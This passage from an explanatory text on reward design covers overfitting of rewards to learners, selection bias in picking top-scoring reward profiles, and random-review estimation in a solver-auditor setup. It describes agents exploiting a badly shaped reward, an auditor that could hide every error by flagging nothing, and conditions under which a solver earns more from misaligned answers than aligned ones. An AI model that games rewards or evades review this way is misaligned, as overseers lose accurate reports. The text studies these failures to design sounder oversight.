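Even if the written value is right, the reward that scores best with one learner may do badly with another. Booth et al. measured this in a version of the food-and-water world with episodes of 200 steps. They trained Q-learning agents ten times under each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger. Then they changed a setting and ranked them again. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written.

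The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Comparison | Rewards | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
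| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.07 means that 53.5% of reward pairs keep the same order. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because ten runs give only an estimate of how well a reward performs, and noise lowers τ even when the true rankings agree. But the largest differences were real. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained with one reward averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger during training at a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 at 0.99.

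Booth et al. also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, which Booth et al. define as rejecting a reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one submitted. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with the algorithm DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

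Rewards can also overfit to easy tasks. The intended policy was optimal under 83% of participants' rewards when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave the agent 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the agent earned the most reward by staying near the water and collecting the 0.5 indefinitely. Most participants had ranked the four combinations of hunger and thirst by how good each one seemed, without working out how the rewards would add up over time. An outer search would catch this error only if it scored the agents in the harder layouts.

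*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* keeps the learning algorithm fixed within each benchmark, so it doesn't test whether searched rewards work with other learners. For two of the benchmarks, the researchers chose a modest learner because a stronger one solves several tasks under almost any reasonable reward, and so may have little need for a carefully searched reward on those tasks. Xie and colleagues' rewards did work for newly trained policies on quadcopters with different masses and starting positions, but that test didn't use a different learner.

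A designer who expects to change the learner can score each reward with several learners and average the results. For example, the designer could use the usual three-task learner, which has a pull of 0.6 towards answering, and another with no pull.

| Penalty | Value with a pull of 0.6 | Value with no pull | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.367 | 0.283 |
| 1.2 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
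| 2 | 0.367 | 0.333 | 0.350 |

A penalty of 1.2 is best for both, but a learner with a pull of 0.7 would answer the hard task at that penalty and bring the value down to 0.200. With the same learner, a penalty of 2 would still give 0.367. If the designer knows only roughly what future learners will be like, 2 is probably the better choice despite its slightly lower average.

Training time is part of the learner, so short-horizon bias is one form of overfitting the reward to the learner. Booth et al. recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. In a reward search, the first is the designer's value and the second is the reward profile. When the learner changes, the designer can keep the value but should expect to search for the profile again.

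### When the best score is partly luck

Suppose eight profiles all have an induced value of 0.30, and the designer scores each one with a standard error of 0.06. Each score is correct on average, but the highest of the eight is usually too high by chance. With normally distributed errors, it exceeds the true value by an average of 1.42 standard errors. The designer would therefore expect a value of about 0.385 from a profile worth 0.30.

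| Equally good profiles | Average excess of the top score, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.034 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.085 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.130 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.150 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of profiles. Scoring each profile on four times as many questions halves it.

This selection bias remains when some profiles really are better. If the designer scores penalties of 2 and 4 on 100 questions each, the higher score averages 0.387, but the true value of the chosen penalty averages 0.355. The bias also makes comparisons with a baseline unfair. A baseline worth 0.35 and scored only once would lose roughly seven times in ten to the highest-scoring of the eight profiles worth 0.30.

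The remedy is to score the winner again on samples that were not used to choose it. The new score is correct on average, however lucky the old one was. The designer should report the new score alone, because averaging it with an old score from an equally large sample would keep half of the bias. If the designer re-scores three finalists and picks the best, the new scores are now part of the selection, so the final estimate needs another set of samples.

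A fresh sample of questions is enough to measure a learner that the designer has already trained and intends to use. But to measure how well the reward would train another learner, the designer has to repeat the training, because the first run may have been lucky.

The results of Booth et al. contain a likely example of selection bias. They picked out one reward because its scores differed so much between two algorithms. With DDQN, it had averaged 232,055 over ten runs, but only about 139,000 over 30 further runs. Booth et al. don't discuss the drop, but selection bias would produce one like it.

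Agarwal and colleagues avoided one form of the bias by measuring their main results with an evaluation separate from the one that guided the search. Their test pairing solvers and auditors from different rounds is more susceptible to this bias. The best of the 64 pairs scored 0.286 and would probably score lower in a new evaluation.

Bandit methods can also underrate a good profile. If it scores poorly by chance in its early trials, the picker tries it less often, so its low average may go uncorrected for a long time. Re-scoring a few of the rarely tried profiles might reveal this, but re-scoring only the winner can't.

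### When the designer judges an unrepresentative sample

In many domains the designer has no answer key and needs an expensive judge, such as a human expert, to tell whether an answer is right. Sending the judge only the answers that an auditor flags saves money, but those answers are not typical, and the auditor can hide every error by flagging nothing.

Agarwal and colleagues propose random review for this situation:

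1. The solver answers or abstains. Abstentions have their own value and don't go to the judge.
2. The auditor flags the answers it classifies as wrong.
3. The judge reviews every flagged answer, and each unflagged answer with probability ρ.

The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither agent can see it. If a review reveals an error the auditor missed, the designer can penalise both agents.

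To estimate the value of all the answers, the designer gives more weight to those that had a lower chance of review:

Ŵ = (1/n) × the sum of g/π over all judged answers.

Here n is the number of submitted answers, g is the value of the outcome according to the judge, and π is the probability that the answer went to the judge. This probability is 1 for answers the auditor flagged and ρ for the others. With ρ = 0.1, each unflagged answer the judge reviewed counts ten times, because it represents about ten unflagged answers. This method is called inverse-probability weighting.

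Suppose the solver submits 100 answers and the auditor flags 20. The judge finds 15 real errors, worth 0.5 each to the designer, and 5 false alarms, worth −0.3 each. Random review selects 8 of the other 80 answers. Of these, 6 are right, worth 1 each, and 2 are wrong, worth −1 each.

| Answers | Judged | Total value of judged answers | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flagged | 20 | 7.5 − 1.5 = 6 | 1 | 6 |
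| 80 not flagged | 8 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 10 | 40 |

The weighted estimate is 46/100 = 0.46. The plain average of the judged answers is 10/28 = 0.36, because flagged answers make up 20 of the 28 judged but only 20 of the 100 submitted. Counting the 72 unjudged answers as correct would give 0.82.

Using the wrong average can lead the outer search to choose a worse profile. Suppose another profile produces an auditor that never flags anything and a solver that is right 70% of the time. Its value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40, and because all its answers have the same chance of review, its plain average is also about 0.40. A search that used plain averages would therefore choose this profile over the one with the active auditor, by 0.40 to 0.36, whereas a search that used the weighted estimate would choose the active auditor's profile, by 0.46 to 0.40.

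The weighted estimate is correct on average but can be very imprecise. If one of the eight reviewed answers had been wrong instead of right, the estimate would have fallen from 0.46 to 0.26. With 100 answers, randomly choosing which to review gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.27. The standard error falls to 0.09 if the designer reviews half of the unflagged answers, or to 0.03 if there are 10,000 answers and the review rate stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues warn about this variance when ρ is small. Their coding experiment doesn't test the protocol.

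Random review may also fail to give the solver a reason to behave well. With a perfect judge, an auditor that flags nothing and ρ = 0.1, a misaligned answer has a 10% chance of being exposed. In the solver-auditor game, a penalty gap of 2 then gives the solver a margin of 0.1 × 2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so misaligned answers still earn more. The gap must exceed 5 for aligned answers to earn more. If the auditor flagged 60% of misaligned answers, their chance of review would rise to 64% and the margin to 0.78 with the same gap.

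A larger penalty can push the solver towards wrong answers if the judge makes mistakes and the auditor flags mostly right answers. Suppose the judge reviews 10% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones, and rejects 80% of the wrong answers it reviews and 20% of the right ones. A wrong answer then has an 8% chance of a penalty and a right answer has a 10% chance, so increasing the penalty lowers the expected reward for right answers more than for wrong ones.

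The weights correct only for which answers reached the judge. If two of the six answers the judge approved in the example were wrong, correct judgments would have given an estimate of 0.06 instead of 0.46. Reviewing more answers would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the judge's errors. The weights also cannot correct a wrong table of values or account for problems missing from the sample, as with the fall in the designer's value on LiveCodeBench.

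Some judges lack the information they need. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a vision-language model scored videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only by watching the videos. Human ratings of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on one set of robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on patient-care tasks. Success on the patient-care tasks can depend on how hard the robot presses, so the judge needs the force readings as well as the video.
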